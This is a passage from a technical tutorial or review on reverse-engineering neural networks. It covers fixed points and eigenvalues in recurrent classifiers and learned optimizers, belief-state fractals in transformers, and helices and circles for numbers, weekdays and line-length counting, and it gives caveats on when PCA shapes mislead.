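The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state, and $B$ holds those with respect to the input. Along an eigenvector of $J$, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, which therefore tells us what the network does with information stored in that direction:

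| Eigenvalue | Effect on a displacement | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Stays almost the same | Memory |
| Size well below 1 | Shrinks quickly | Discarding old input |
| Size above 1 | Grows | Separating two outcomes |
| Complex pair with angle $\theta$ | Turns by $\theta$ per step | Rotation, for rhythms |

A fixed point is an attractor if all its eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1. A saddle attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others.

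The last step is to plot the fixed points in the plane of the leading principal components, together with the states the network visited. PCA serves only for plotting here, since $q$ and the eigenvalues come from the full network.

### A memory with one number

The simplest case is a state that consists of a single number:

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_t$$

After $k$ further steps, $\lambda^k$ of an input is left. With $\lambda = 0.99$, about 37% remains after 100 steps. With $\lambda = 0.9$, only about 0.003% does. We can express the same fact as a time constant, the number of steps after which 37% remains:

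$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}$$

This gives about 100 steps for 0.99 and 9.5 for 0.9.

A PCA plot can't distinguish these two networks, because in both the states lie on a line and PC1 explains all the variance. Yet one network adds up roughly the last hundred inputs, while the other uses little more than the last ten. The eigenvalue distinguishes them and predicts how much the output will change if we alter an input at a given position. Dynamics therefore support a claim about an algorithm better than a static plot does.

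The example also shows why PCA often finds the memory of a recurrent network. If the inputs are random and independent with variance 1, the variance of the state settles at $1/(1-\lambda^2)$, which is about 50 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 5.3 for $\lambda = 0.9$. Directions that accumulate input therefore tend to become leading components, while directions with a short memory tend to have little variance, even if the network needs them.

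### Switches and rhythms

With a nonlinear rule, a single number can also act as a switch. Take

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + x_t)$$

where $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. Near ±0.96 a displacement shrinks to a sixth at each step, and near 0 it doubles. The network therefore stores one bit, and the unstable point at 0 is the border between its two values. From 0.96, an input of −1 moves the state to 0.72, from which it returns. An input of −3 moves it to −0.80, from which it continues to −0.96. The analysis even predicts the threshold, an input of about −1.92, which puts the state exactly at 0.

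Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three such bits. Brief input pulses could set each bit to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the saddles control the switching, Sussillo and Barak increased the size of one pulse in small steps. As the pulse grew, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other attractor. The first three principal components showed the memory states well but not the pulses, which lay in other directions.

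Another network, with 200 units, received a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies and had to produce a sine wave at that frequency. For each input, the network's state traced a loop around a fixed point. The eigenvalues at that point closely predicted the wave's frequency, although the state never came near the point. Smooth data alone can produce a loop in a PCA plot, so the match in frequency is much better evidence of the network's mechanism than the loop is.

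### The line in sentiment classifiers

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to real text, classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on each of three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM (long short-term memory) trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps.

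In a PCA of the network's states from 1,000 test reviews, two or three components explained about 90% of the variance, far fewer than in an untrained network. In the plane of the first two components, the state started near the middle and moved toward one end during a positive review and toward the other during a negative one.

This looks like a running total, which a network can keep with a line attractor, a row of fixed points along which the state stays where it is until an input pushes it. The eigenvalue along the row must be close to 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, and these lay along a line pointing in the same direction as the output weights. The slowest mode, the eigenvector with the longest memory, had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the slowest mode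 would still hold about 84% of the first word's effect at the end of the review, and the next two about 17%.

To see what each word contributes, they considered only the slowest mode. A word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end then changes the final state by approximately

$$\lambda_1^k\; r_1\,(\ell_1^\top B x)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ are the left and right eigenvectors of $J$. The number in brackets is the part of the word's push that the mode retains, and the network stores it along $r_1$. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" gave numbers of opposite sign, neutral words gave numbers near zero, and $r_1$ pointed along the line. The candidate algorithm therefore gives every word a value, adds up the values, and answers according to the sign of the sum.

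This description predicts single steps well. When they computed the next state from the linear rule at the nearest fixed point, the error was about 10% of the state's length. But the errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so they attribute the drop in accuracy to the approximation rather than to linearity itself. The analysis seems to identify the right kind of computation, but it does not provide a working replacement for the network.

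Accuracy scores also indicate that adding up word values is enough for most of the task. On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order and only adds up word values was right 93.4% of the time, against 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a similar design. On film reviews from IMDB, it scored 88.5%, more than any of the four recurrent networks. The small lead of the LSTM and GRU on Yelp must come from something else.

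### How "not" changes the next word

The candidate algorithm can't handle negation, for one, because adding the values of "not" and "bad" does not give the meaning of "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that a GRU trained on Yelp reviews lost about 4% in accuracy when they shuffled the words of each review, so the GRU did use word order.

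If "not" changes the effect of the next word, it must change $B$, the matrix that determines how strongly each word pushes the state. They therefore measured how much $B$ changed after each of the 10,000 most common words. The largest changes came after words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". These words push the state off the line, and the words that follow have a different effect until the state returns, which takes about five to ten steps.

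The top two principal components of the ordinary states did not contain these movements. That fits the variance formula above, because the movements are short-lived, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in the two main directions. A separate PCA, fitted only to the states that follow such modifier words, recovered a plane containing 96.2% of those states' variance, but this was possible only after the analysis of $B$ had shown which states to use.

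They then ablated the plane, removing it from the state at every step. This disrupted the network's handling of context, but the network still added up word values as before. The 2019 study had no such intervention, so this is the stronger evidence that the network's computation has two separable parts.

They also implemented the revised algorithm as a separate model. It adds up word values, but 400 modifier words temporarily change the values of the words after them, and words at the beginning and end of the review are weighted differently. The model reached 95.6% accuracy on Yelp, closing about 90% of the gap between simply adding word values and the GRU. Comparing its individual mistakes with the GRU's would be a stricter test of how well the two match.

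### Several classes and the simplex

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that networks that sort texts into $N$ exclusive classes keep their running totals on an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

The simplex has one dimension fewer than there are classes because only the differences between the class totals affect the answer. Suppose a text contains five words that indicate sport, three that indicate politics and two that indicate business. The totals (5, 3, 2) lead to the same answer as (6, 4, 3), so the network can subtract the mean and keep (1.67, −0.33, −1.33). These numbers always add up to zero, which leaves two dimensions. In that plane, the three kinds of words push the network's state in directions 120 degrees apart, toward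 the corners of an equilateral triangle.

Aitken and colleagues first tested this with an artificial language that had one evidence word per class and a neutral word. With three classes, the top two components accounted for more than 97% of the variance, and the states filled a triangle. With $N$ classes, for $N$ up to ten, the top $N-1$ components accounted for more than 95%. In networks trained on news articles, the states formed a less regular triangle for three categories and a less regular tetrahedron for four.

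Other kinds of labels produced other shapes:

| Task | Shape | What the network keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive classes | Simplex with $N-1$ dimensions | Differences between the class totals |
| Star ratings, three or five levels | Plane | Roughly, how positive and how strong the wording is |
| Two independent emotion labels | Square | A separate total for each label |

Two dimensions were enough for the network to classify reviews by star rating, although five exclusive classes could have required four. Aitken and colleagues attribute the reduction to the words in the reviews. They counted how often each word occurred in each class and applied singular value decomposition to the table of counts. Two dimensions captured more than 95% of the variation in the counts.

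That result weakens the evidence from the shape alone. If word counts already form a triangle or a plane, many networks trained on the texts will show one, however they process the words. Even a network that uses only the last few informative words could have states in a triangle. The eigenvalues are evidence against that explanation for the three-class networks, where exactly two modes lasted about as long as an average document. Both lay in the plane of the triangle, and nearly all the others faded within a few words. Training choices also affect the shape, since a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions.

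### Intent detection

The simplex rule did not fully hold in a later study. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small recurrent networks to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant. Their first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents of nearly equal frequency, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but with 20 hidden units, four components explained 95% of the variance in the GRU and in a basic recurrent network, and five did in the LSTM. The number of components also varied with layer size.

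These networks also differed in their fixed points, with a few isolated ones where the earlier text classifiers had a whole line or triangle of them. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), by the same authors, had already reported this. The 2026 paper lists 3 to 5 attractors and 4 to 16 saddles in each of four networks that classify seven intents. The final states still formed seven distinct clusters, each in the direction of the output weights for its intent.

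The network may not need an attractor for every intent, because it produces its output when the sentence ends, whether or not the state has settled. Four dimensions can't hold six independent totals, although they can contain seven different directions. This suggests that the networks store less than a full count for each intent. But later layers might use the components beyond the 95% cut-off, and the word-count analysis by Aitken and colleagues might explain the missing dimensions if some intents share much of their vocabulary. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues located and classified the fixed points but did not analyse how inputs move the state around them, so their candidate algorithm is less specific than the one for sentiment.

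Their second dataset, ATIS, contains questions about air travel, about 74% of which have the same intent, asking about flights. The trained network needed nine components to explain 95% of the variance. It was right 93.7% of the time overall but failed on many rare intents. To find out why, they measured how well each intent's final states separate from those of other intents, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also measured the cosine between those states and the matching output weights, which shows how closely the two align. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its best value is 1.

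| Intent | Training examples | Separation | Alignment of output | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Aircraft | 81 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Flight number | 12 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Questions about flight numbers form a separate group, but the output weights for flight numbers don't point toward it. Questions about aircraft overlap with other groups, yet the network still classifies most of them correctly. A plot of the clusters would therefore be misleading in both cases. The explanation is plausible but rests on very few cases, since the last three intents have only six to nine test questions each. Turning the output weights for flight numbers toward their cluster would test it directly.

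### Momentum in learned optimizers

In the studies of text, researchers had to propose the algorithm themselves. Learned optimizers allow a comparison with algorithms that engineers already use. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, based on the gradient, which indicates how the error changes with each parameter. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks to do this job:

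$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad p_{k+1} = p_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient for the parameter $p_k$, and $w$ holds the output weights. They trained such networks on four tasks, from linear regression to training an image classifier. All four networks had a lower average error during a run, the measure used to train them, than well-tuned standard optimizers.

A standard optimizer called momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients:

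$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g_k$$

This is the equation for the memory with one number, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. Near a fixed point, a learned optimizer follows an equation of this form, apart from a constant, along each eigenvector, so its eigenvalues correspond to values of $\beta$.

The correspondence proves little by itself, because any smooth recurrent network reduces to such equations near a stable fixed point. The best evidence comes from one optimizer for linear regression, which performed as well as momentum. A single principal component explained nearly all the variance of its states, and one eigenvalue was clearly separate from the rest. That eigenvalue and its learning rate matched the task's best momentum settings, which the researchers could derive mathematically. When they ran only this mode, it behaved almost exactly like the full network. With more training,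 the optimizer began to outperform momentum, so the match holds for only one stage of its training.

The other mechanisms they found go beyond momentum:

- The updates stop growing in proportion when gradients become very large, as in the standard technique of gradient clipping.
- In two of the four tasks, the state moves along a fixed path even when the gradient is zero, which changes the learning rate over time like a preset schedule.
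- Large gradients lower the learning rate. When the researchers held the gradient at different values, the fixed points formed an S-shaped curve, and the learning rate fell toward its ends.

Standard methods such as RMSProp also take smaller steps when gradients are large, by dividing by a running average of the gradients' size. The analysis showed that the learned optimizers use a different algorithm to get a similar effect, moving the state to another fixed point.

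The optimizer for the image classifier behaved less simply. Its states settled anywhere along a line of fixed points, and several modes resembled momentum. The states also followed different paths for different layers of the classifier, but the researchers stress that this finding is correlational and that some other factor may explain it. They have not explained how the separate mechanisms work together.

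### Where the method breaks down

Fixed points describe what the network would do if its input stayed constant. Sussillo and Barak chose tasks in which the input was constant or came in brief pulses, and left continually changing inputs to later work. Text changes at every step, but the method works for sentiment because most words hardly move the state, so it stays close to the line. If every input moved the state a lot, the state might never come near a fixed point, and the linear rule there would be of little use. We can check whether the rule applies by comparing predicted and actual states one step ahead, as in the sentiment study, although the average error can be small even when the prediction is poor for an important word such as "not".

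The search for fixed points also finds only those it can reach from its starting states, so it cannot rule out others. The cut-off for $q$ matters too, because a state at a slow point may stay effectively fixed over a 20-word question but drift noticeably over a long document.

Tasks with many dimensions are harder to study because we can't plot a whole simplex beyond the tetrahedron, and the ATIS network already has nine components. Aitken and colleagues point out that adding up evidence can't by itself solve tasks such as translation or predicting the next word, though it may be part of the solution. Each layer of a transformer also usually has its own weights. Without a single rule $F$ that the network applies at every layer, there are no fixed points of the kind that explain the line in a sentiment classifier.

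## Belief states, numbers and calendars in transformers

Transformers have no single rule to iterate, so researchers who study them need another source of candidate algorithms, such as the training data. If we know exactly what process generated the data, we can work out what an ideal predictor would have to track, and then look for it in the activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this with small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024).

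### A fractal predicted in advance

Their data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If the belief is the row vector $\eta$ and the next token is $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

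$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the model, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their simplest example generates a 0, a 1 and a random bit, over and over. It has three hidden states, in which the next token is 0, 1 or random, and each starts with probability 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came up 1 (probability 1/6). The next token is random in the first case and 0 in the second. Dividing both probabilities by their total of 1/2 gives a 2/3 chance that the next token is random and a 1/3 chance that it is 0.

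| Tokens so far | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. The second token is certain to be 0 following "0, 1", but has probability 3/4 of being 1 following "1, 0". A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two beliefs.

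The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the state moves to each of the other two with probability $x$ and otherwise stays the same. Each state has a preferred token, which it emits with probability $\alpha$. With $x=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.85$, seeing a token once raises the probability of the state that prefers it from 0.33 to 0.85, and seeing it again raises the probability to 0.97. If a different token comes second instead, the probabilities become 0.36 for the first token's state, 0.59 for the second token's state and 0.05 for the remaining state.

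Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted triangle inside it, and the next token does the same. The beliefs for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues found this fractal in the transformer's final activations using linear regression rather than PCA. They calculated the correct belief $b$ for every input and fitted a linear map $b \approx Wa + c$ from the activations $a$. The match needs controls because regression chooses the plane that best fits the expected result, whereas PCA chooses directions without using that result. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which preserves the fractal as a whole, the same procedure put every activation near the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also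 worked on the other 80%.

The theory assigned a position to every input in advance, so each of thousands of points could have contradicted it. A shape noticed only afterwards is weaker evidence, because we don't know how many other shapes would have seemed equally meaningful or how many planes someone looked at first. The prediction could also have failed in a network that works well. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves another of their tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

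However, Mess3 can't be used to tell whether a network represents beliefs or only predictions. With the settings above, the ideal probability of each token is 0.66 times the belief in its state, plus 0.11. The output probabilities of any network that predicts well must therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal.

For this reason, the paper also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. But this required joining the activations of all layers, since no single layer contained the full geometry. The regression fits a linear map plus a constant, which can send 36 points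 in general position to any chosen locations if the activation space has 35 or more dimensions. The result therefore shows that the network distinguishes the beliefs, but the regression could have produced part of their arrangement.

### Steering the beliefs

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the same trained Mess3 network. They moved the activations from three starting beliefs toward 496 target beliefs across the triangle and compared the network's output with the next-token probabilities that each belief implies.

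| How they chose the plane | Error in reading beliefs | Error after steering | Variance in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Training on intervention results | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The plane from ordinary regression gives nearly perfect readings, but steering in it has almost no effect. The weight that a regression gives to a principal component is

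$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the component's covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of inputs and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has $\lambda=0$, so a component with hardly any variance can get an enormous weight. In this network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, which may be no more than rounding error, had 91.5% of the squared weight. Ridge regression sets $\lambda$ above zero, and Emneby and colleagues chose the value that gave the best steering. This reduced the steering error by 99%.

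The network therefore uses a plane of beliefs, but the fractal is visibly distorted there. The near-perfect fractal from ordinary regression depends on directions that the network does not use.

### How attention builds the beliefs

Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, while a transformer's attention step processes all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked how a one-layer transformer tracks beliefs despite this difference. PCA alone, with slight rotations in some plots, showed a fractal after the attention step that didn't match the beliefs and another after the MLP that did.

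They explain the earlier fractal by what attention can do, which is to add up separate contributions from the tokens:

$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, and the bracket is the change in the belief about the current state $S_d$ from seeing token $z_s$ alone. For Mess3 this change is multiplied by $1-3x$ with each step back, so the attention weights should be too. With $x = 0.15$, they should fall to 55%, 30% and 17% of their initial value after one, two and three steps. The trained weights closely followed this pattern.

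The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when $x$ is greater than 1/3. The factor is then negative, so the contributions should alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, a transformer with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and performed worse, and adding a second head solved the problem. This is better evidence for an algorithm than the fractal alone, because the theory predicted both the weights and the failure with one head.

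The MLP then has to correct the sum. With $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, ten identical tokens in a row give their state a value of 0.92 in the sum, while Bayes' rule gives 0.82. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the correction as a smooth warping but do not explain how the MLP computes it. Their formula for the attention step is also less accurate when $\alpha$ is outside the range 0.2 to 0.6.

Studies of larger models have mixed results. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a student model on text from a teacher model steered through eight hidden states. Ridge regression recovered a noisy version of the ideal observer's beliefs from the student. The $R^2$ was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, a difference the paper attributes to knowledge of how one state constrains the next. *Extracting Algorithms in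 Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that beliefs are easy to read from the language model OLMo-2-1B, but that interventions on them fail completely, even when they replace the whole activation, so choosing better directions can't fix the problem.

### Weekdays and months

Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, so researchers who study large language models usually have to start from a shape in the activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They grouped similar directions and applied PCA to the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. The circles usually appeared in PCs 2 and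 3, because PC1 measured intensity.

They then tested whether the models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components at the weekday or month token to a circle with the days or months in calendar order. They then moved the point on the circle to another day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its mean. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by 2.58 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favor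 of the new answer.

Intervening on the circle also had more effect than swapping all five components. That comparison is uneven, because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any information about the original day. The fit to a circle is by itself weak evidence for the shape. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so if the five components varied only with the day, even a random arrangement would fit the circle with an $R^2$ of 5/6 on average, or 5/11 for twelve months. Better evidence is that the circle appears in the top two components at many layers without any fitting.

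Engels and colleagues also suggest that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts with explicit times, PC1 encoded the hour, and the weekdays formed a ring in PCs 2 and 3.

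They then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the ring, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, changed it by 1.1 hours, and the opposite move changed it by −1.8 hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the ring at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved inward and did not fill the arc between them.

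The ring therefore seems to hold seven separate states in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the stepped response comes from the scores of the weekday tokens, but the steering by hour doesn't depend on that part.

### A helix for adding numbers

For ordinary addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these correctly. In GPT-J, PC1 of the activations after the first layer rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, also showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves into a generalised helix:

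$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^\top$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To find $C$, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and used linear regression.

As in modular addition, several circles give a clearer answer than one. On the circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error in adding 27 and 15 could give 41 or 43 instead of 42. The circle with period 10 gives only the last digit, but its neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart.

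To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with an approximation of the right number's activation. The table shows how much each approximation raised the score of the right answer at the layer where it worked best.

| Replacement | Increase in score | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
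| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than PCA with no more dimensions. It effectively has only eight, because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The components with the most variance are therefore not quite the ones most useful for addition. However, nine principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$, so the helix does not capture everything the model uses about a number.

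Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn this into the answer. With 20 of the 448 attention heads, they recovered 84% of the effect of all heads. They then replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with fitted waves and kept all other neurons at their means. This preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs.

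They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step in which the model multiplies sines and cosines. A helix for $a+b$ would also appear if the model added the angles with the Pizza algorithm or some other method. Their evidence shows where the addition happens and what its input and output are, but not which algorithm the model uses.

### Adding months in base 10

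The number helix also matters for calendars. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model could turn the circle of months by six places, which would take it straight from August to February. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

To look for the intermediate 14, they used directions trained by distributed alignment search to copy the result of the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model answered 14. Across the month questions, it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different answers, although both mean September, and the model never answered with a month. In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question made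 the model answer "February", and such transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

The timing also suggests that the model doesn't use the circle of months to do the addition. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer doesn't appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, the activations instead form circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary addition.

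This is consistent with the intervention by Engels and colleagues. Under both candidates, changing August to September in the input moves the answer from February to March, so moving the input around its circle can't distinguish them. Engels and colleagues also studied other models, and Mistral 7B might still add on the calendar circle.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons at layer 18. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer left it at 86%. Each neuron responds with a single period and writes to the circle that has the same period.

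Llama's MLP multiplies two weighted sums in each neuron. For calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum responds to one input and the second sum responds to the other. The Clock requires this kind of multiplication. For ordinary addition, both sums respond to both inputs in all 28 neurons, so the evidence for a Clock is less direct there. How the model converts 14 to February is also unexplained.

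### Counting characters in a line

Many documents have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts their text must also predict the line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn how many characters each token contains, keep count of the characters in the current line, and compare that count with the width of earlier lines.

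They averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix. The 95% applies only to the averages, since averaging removes everything else that varies between tokens. A linear regression could also predict the count from single activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear fit is compatible with a strongly curved representation.

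One attention head uses this curve to compare the current count with the line width, which has a similar curve. In the original activations, the directions for equal counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The head's weights rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. If the counts lay on a straight line, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, so their product with the width would not peak at the right place.

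This head responds almost equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the relevant values along a curve in two dimensions. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without in 91% of pairs.

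Two experiments tested the six-dimensional subspace. In the first, removing its leading components greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The second used a single prompt in which the line had 42 characters, the limit was 50 and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed 10. Replacing only the six coordinates with those of another count changed whether the model broke the line.

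Gurnee and colleagues plot these effects but don't report what share of the behaviour they explain. As a control for the removal, they used a random subspace of equal size, which holds very little variance, but variance alone would not easily explain why the effect is specific to line breaks. Their account is more complete than those for weekdays and numbers because it describes how the model builds the curve, compares it with another and uses the result.

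### Graphs learned from the context

All these shapes developed during training. Park and colleagues, in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), studied shapes that appear while a model reads a prompt. They placed unrelated words at random on a square grid and listed the words visited by a random walk between neighbours. For a ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours. The prompt never describes the grid or ring, but with enough context, the words' activations in models such as Llama-3.1-8B come to mirror that layout.

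*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models form map-like representations but often can't use them flexibly for other purposes. Finding such a map therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to predict the next word.

A model doesn't need a map to succeed at the original task either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with grids of 9 and 16 words and scores a model by the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. Its plots mark when a model could begin to succeed by copying a word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. An even simpler strategy, repeating the word before the current one, gets a perfect score because the walk has just arrived from that neighbour.

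Copying could also produce the shape. Attention often carries information from one token to the next, which would mix each word's activation with those of its neighbours. Suppose ten words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors of equal length, and we add half of each neighbour's vector to each word's vector. The words then form a perfect circle in ring order on PCs 1 and 2, which explain 60% of the variance, although nothing in the calculation represents the ring as a whole.

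That shows only that copying could explain the result. To test whether it does, we could leave one connection between neighbours out of the walk. A model that uses a map should still give the missing neighbour a higher probability than a distant word, whereas a model that simply copies should give both the same probability.

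## Shapes that PCA produces without any matching computation

Copying between neighbours can produce a ring because it makes words that are close on the ring similar. Anything else that makes neighbours similar can do the same, even if it is unrelated to the task. A circle, an arch or a wave in a PCA plot may therefore reflect only smooth activations or a pattern in the training data.

### Why similar neighbours give waves

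The factorisation $H_c = U\Sigma V^\top$ explains the waves. The scores on a PCA plot are the columns of $U$, each multiplied by its singular value, and the columns of $U$ are eigenvectors of the $N\times N$ matrix $G = H_cH_c^\top$. The entry $G_{ij}$ is the dot product of the centred activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, so it measures how similar those activations are.

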